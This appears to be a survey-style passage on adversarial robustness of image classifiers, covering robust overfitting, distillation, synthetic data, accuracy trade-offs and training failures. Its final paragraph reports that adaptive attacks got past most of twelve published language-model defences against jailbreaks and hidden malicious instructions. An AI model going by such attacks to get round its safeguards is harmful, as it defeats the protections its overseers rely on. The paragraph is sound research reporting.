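CURE reaches 83% to 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and the gradient penalty reaches 92% of it on ImageNet under AutoAttack. A network can therefore gain most of the robustness that adversarial training gives at these radii without training on perturbed images. But both methods penalize sensitivity to small changes around each image, which the clean loss does not. Their success supports the view that standard training produces fragile networks largely because its objective does not penalize fragility.

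The pReLU result is different because the objective stays the same. A bias towards large margins can favour either a fragile or a robust boundary, depending on the activation. The result complicates Li and Li's account of how features compete during training. Their activation is also cubic for small inputs, so the feature that is learned faster early on tends to dominate. In their data this is a weak feature that an attacker can erase, while in Min and Vidal's it is a cluster centre, which is robust. The activation therefore affects whether one feature dominates, but the robustness of that feature depends on the data.

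CURE's 20 epochs of further training are consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which a standard network already has the robust features and further training only has to remove the small mixtures around them. However, 20 epochs might also be long enough to learn new features. Measuring how far each filter turns during CURE would help distinguish these possibilities. The same test is harder to interpret under adversarial training because the perturbed images themselves could teach the network new features.

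## How far does robustness from adversarial training extend to new data and other perturbations?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on particular images under a particular attack, and only part of the resulting robustness carries over to new images or other perturbations. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, was far more robust on its training images than on new ones. Larger networks and more data have since raised robust accuracy on new images substantially, but robustness to other kinds of perturbation has improved less reliably.

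### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and records the result of any stronger attack that becomes known. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The model is a WideResNet with 94 layers, each 16 times wider than in the original design. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 with 300 million additional synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same test.

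*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy at the same radius for ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer trained with synthetic images from a pool of 50 million. The leaderboard did not list this model in April 2026, so the result still needs an independent check.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's best ImageNet result at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 as 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The model is a large Swin Transformer with MeanSparse, an operation applied after adversarial training that removes small variations in a network's features. The robust figure may be too high. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the 94-layer WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the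 result without the operation.

### Robust overfitting

With standard training, a network can usually keep training long after it fits its training data without becoming less accurate on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that with adversarial training, robust error on test images starts to rise at some point, often soon after the learning rate drops, while robust error on training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets. Stopping adversarial training at its best epoch gave about as much robustness as most of the newer training methods of the time.

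In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108, then fell to 42.5% by the end of training. They attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck". A car image's training label gives "truck" a probability of zero, so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels.

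To measure this, they took attacked test images of each class and recorded how much each feature in the last hidden layer added to that class's score. They then calculated the cosine similarity between these lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the sum is at most 90.

| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Shared features, best epoch | Shared features, last epoch |
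|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The networks that lost more of their shared features also lost more robust accuracy. Below a radius of 8/255 the trend reverses, and at 2/255 neither shared features nor robust accuracy changes much. Wei and colleagues argue that the trend reverses because networks trained at very large radii never learn many shared features.

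They also analysed a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two classes. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier gives weight w₁ to all the class-specific features and w₂ to all the shared ones, and the loss is the best wrong score minus the right one. The wrong class that scores highest is the one that benefits most from the random variation in the shared features. On average, a shared feature therefore separates the right class from its closest rival by only μ − σ/√π, the mean of the smaller of two such features. An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce either kind of separation by 2ε, so training keeps

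- the class-specific features while 2ε < μ
- the shared features while 2ε < μ − σ/√π.

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features at a radius of about 0.36 and the class-specific ones at 0.5. Between these radii, using the shared features would still improve robust accuracy but would not lower the loss. The calculation shows that training with an adversarial loss can discard useful robust features. It does not explain overfitting, because it assumes unlimited data, so there is no gap between training and test images.

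### Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

In distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. These "soft" labels can reduce robust overfitting, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because they contain information about similarities between classes, such as that a car looks a little like a truck. But a more robust teacher sometimes makes the student less robust.

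Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks with six robust training methods and counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so wrong labels cannot be the main reason that small ones fail.

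Lee and Chung analysed a two-layer student network with cubic activations, trained on images made of patches, a setup much like Li and Li's. Most images contain a robust feature u, but a few contain another robust feature v, which the student cannot represent. After the student has learned u, it cannot usefully reduce its loss on the images with v. If the labels are certain, it eventually memorises the random noise in those images. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to overwhelm u in new images, and the robust error rises to at least about one half. If a teacher gives the images with v uncertain labels instead, training no longer pushes the student to memorise them.

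In their experiments with two teachers, the more robust teacher produced less robust students. The stronger teacher, a WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 66.10% on RobustBench, compared with 57.71% for the weaker one, a WideResNet-34-20. Unlike the weaker teacher, the stronger one was very confident about the images that the student could not learn. Averaged over five distillation methods, accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.68% for students of the stronger teacher and 50.59% for students of the weaker one. The students' robust accuracy under PGD fell by 7.23 percentage points after its peak with the stronger teacher, but by only 0.53 with the weaker one.

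Lee and Chung found the same relationship between uncertainty and student robustness across a wider collection of public models, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the two teachers explains the result. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew, both in ordinary adversarial training and with the confident teacher. This is stronger evidence of a cause than Wei and colleagues' measurements, which show only that shared features and robust accuracy decline together. To compare the two explanations directly, we could train on learnable images alone and measure the shared features. If the network lost these features without losing robustness, losing them could not be the main cause of robust overfitting.

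### How many examples does robustness require?

Overfitting suggests that robust networks lack training data. Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, an input x with label y = +1 or −1 is

x = yθ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates

The unknown vector θ has length √d. A natural classifier averages the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as its weights w.

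Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. If w comes from a single example, the score for the right label on a new input averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But each weight contains noise five times as large as its true value, so the absolute values of the weights sum to about 40,700. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.5 lowers the score by half of that sum, about 20,300, and fools the classifier almost every time.

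Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With five examples, the classifier withstands the attack slightly more than half the time, and with ten, more than 99% of the time. If we knew θ exactly, the attacker could lower the score by only 5,000, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on this task.

The gap grows with dimension. In a million dimensions with σ = 15.8, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but it takes about 50 to resist half of the attacks. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a suitable noise level, the number of examples any learning algorithm needs for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy. The formula does not predict how many photographs a network needs, because photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds.

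### What synthetic data and scale have achieved

Generative models now supply much of the additional data. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/2, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, varying the proportion of synthetic images. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
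| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 percentage points. A network trained only on synthetic images did almost as well on real test images as the best network, so robustness can carry over from good synthetic images to real ones, although the image generator itself was trained on real images. The synthetic images also seem to prevent robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues' networks became more robust when training was extended from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs without early stopping.

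The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older generator has a robust accuracy of 63.38%. The same architecture reaches 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator, though other details of training also changed. Among networks trained with older generators, robust accuracy was only slightly higher with 100 million images than with 1 million, rising from 56.66% to 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 and from 64.20% to 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

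Extra computation also gives diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. The record of 74.97% took the larger ViT-L/2 and 10,000 epochs. Judging by the reported training speeds, the larger model used about 16 times as much computing time to gain less than 4 percentage points.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, data and image quality. The formulas predict a plateau near 90% for perturbations of size 8/255, and approaching it would take an impractical amount of computation. People also misclassified some of the attacked images that fooled the best network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some attacks had changed the image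 so much that its original label no longer fitted. The predicted plateau lies far outside the range of the experiments, and the human study was small, so 90% is a rough estimate.

### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Papers on robust networks often leave out how accurate a comparable network would be with standard training. Bunzel collected this figure for almost all of the 186 robust models in RobustBench. In about half of the cases, no published result existed for the same architecture, so he used the result for a similar architecture.

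| Dataset and attack | Average loss of clean accuracy, all comparisons | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

These averages include many early models and compare networks with different training schedules. About a quarter of the CIFAR models with ℓ∞ training also used additional data. A standard network with the same additional data might be more accurate than the baseline, so Bunzel's figures could understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy in those cases.

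How much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends strongly on the perturbation radius. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at radii that appear to be in the ℓ2 norm. Clean accuracy was 79.00% with standard training, and 79.28%, 74.30% and 69.88% with adversarial training at radii of 0.25, 1 and 3. At a radius of 0.25, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 45.92% to 73.60% without lowering clean accuracy.

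Tsipras and colleagues constructed data on which accuracy and robustness must conflict, but Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in the usual image datasets and found no such conflict. Adding synthetic data raised clean and robust accuracy together, which supports the view that much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is due to having too few examples. Wu and colleagues' best network has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, which is above the 94.78% of the standard WideResNet-28-10 listed on RobustBench but below the 99.5% of the best standard networks.

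Some of the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable at a radius of 8/255 if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that attacks at this radius can make an image unrecognisable. Their claim is compatible with Yang and colleagues' measurements, because photographs that are far apart can still lie close to ambiguous pictures. Kienitz and colleagues found that training on ambiguous pictures lowered clean accuracy.

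Combining two networks can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier, and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. At the time it was one of the few models above 95% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is about 4 percentage points below that of the best single network on the leaderboard.

### When adversarial training goes wrong

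When there are few training examples, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than standard training would against attacks that remove information about the class, for example by covering part of an object. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang demonstrated this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023).

A linear example shows how adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on noise. Suppose the first coordinate of each input is 4 times its label, which is 1 or −1, and another 1,600 coordinates contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker can move the first coordinate towards zero by 2 and cannot change the rest. With 100 training examples, some direction in the noise happens to separate the two classes with a margin of about 4. Standard training by gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which gives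 equal weight to the first coordinate and this accidental direction. In adversarial training, the attack reduces the first coordinate to 2 times the label, so the classifier gives it half as much weight as the noise direction.

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | less than 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 2.3% | 15.9% |

When the data has only one useful feature, adversarial training that weakens it makes the classifier rely more on chance patterns in the training set. This harm disappears with enough data, because no direction in the noise can then separate the classes. Small ℓ∞ perturbations of photographs usually have a different effect, because they mainly disrupt weak features and leave robust ones intact.

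Training can also fail to settle if the network and the attacker take turns to respond fully to each other. Balcan and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). We can see it in the linear example with data points z and −z at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Suppose that, after every attack, we train to convergence on the attacked points before attacking again:

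1. The weights z are all positive, so the attacker moves z to the point (0.75, −0.05, …, −0.05). Training to convergence makes the weights point in the direction of that point.
2. The small weights are now negative, so the attacker raises the small coordinates instead and moves z to (0.75, 0.45, …, 0.45). Training makes the weights point there.
3. All the weights are positive again, and the attacker returns to the point in step 1.

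The weights alternate forever between these two directions. The direction from step 1 misclassifies even the clean data, and the one from step 2 has a boundary only 0.21 from the data. Yet there is a stable solution, in which the attacker moves the small coordinates exactly to zero and the best response is (1, 0, …, 0). The attacker then gains nothing by changing the attack. Balcan and colleagues proved that their game also has a unique stable solution of this kind and that it is robust. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights a little after each attack, which is why it converged on this example in the earlier calculation.

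Training with one-step attacks can fail more suddenly. Robust accuracy may rise for many epochs and then drop to almost zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. At 12/255, its robust accuracy was 0.00%, though its clean accuracy was still 80.23%. Starting FGSM from a random point also gave 0.00% robust accuracy at 12/255. A version with stronger noise avoided the collapse and reached 30.17%, and one that changes the norm of the training attack reached 32.13%. Wei and colleagues found that the measure of shared features dropped to 2.1 after such a collapse, but this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

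### Other norms, larger radii and different images

Robustness in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. On CIFAR-10, a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to that same size. An ℓ2 attacker with the usual radius of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker can. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Training on several norms at once reduces this weakness, but only for the norms included.

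Networks can be robust in the ℓ2 norm if they are trained for it. Wu and colleagues report 86.06% robust and 97.00% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The robust accuracy is much higher than their result for ℓ∞, partly because the ℓ2 attack at this radius is weaker.

Larger radii remain difficult even for networks trained on them. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 was 46.95% accurate under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing would give 10%. Overlap between the classes in the dataset cannot explain the decline up to 16/255, because Yang and colleagues found that even the closest training images of different classes are more than twice that far apart.

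Robustness also declines when the test images come from a different source or have been altered, for instance by fog or blur. *OODRobustBench* (2024), by Lin Li and colleagues, tested 706 robust models on 23 such shifts and 6 kinds of attack absent from their training. Most models lost much of their robustness. Models that were more robust on ordinary test images also tended to be more robust on the shifted ones, so progress on the standard benchmark partly carries over. But Li and colleagues predict from this relationship that existing methods would remain far from robust on shifted data even if they became nearly perfect on the benchmark.

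Language models have a similar problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, often with examples of known attacks. But a prompt can be reworded in countless ways, and no norm separates the rewordings that keep its meaning from those that do not, so the training covers only some kinds of attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, some based on training, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Training against word replacements also gave Hou and Liu's text classifiers only limited robustness.
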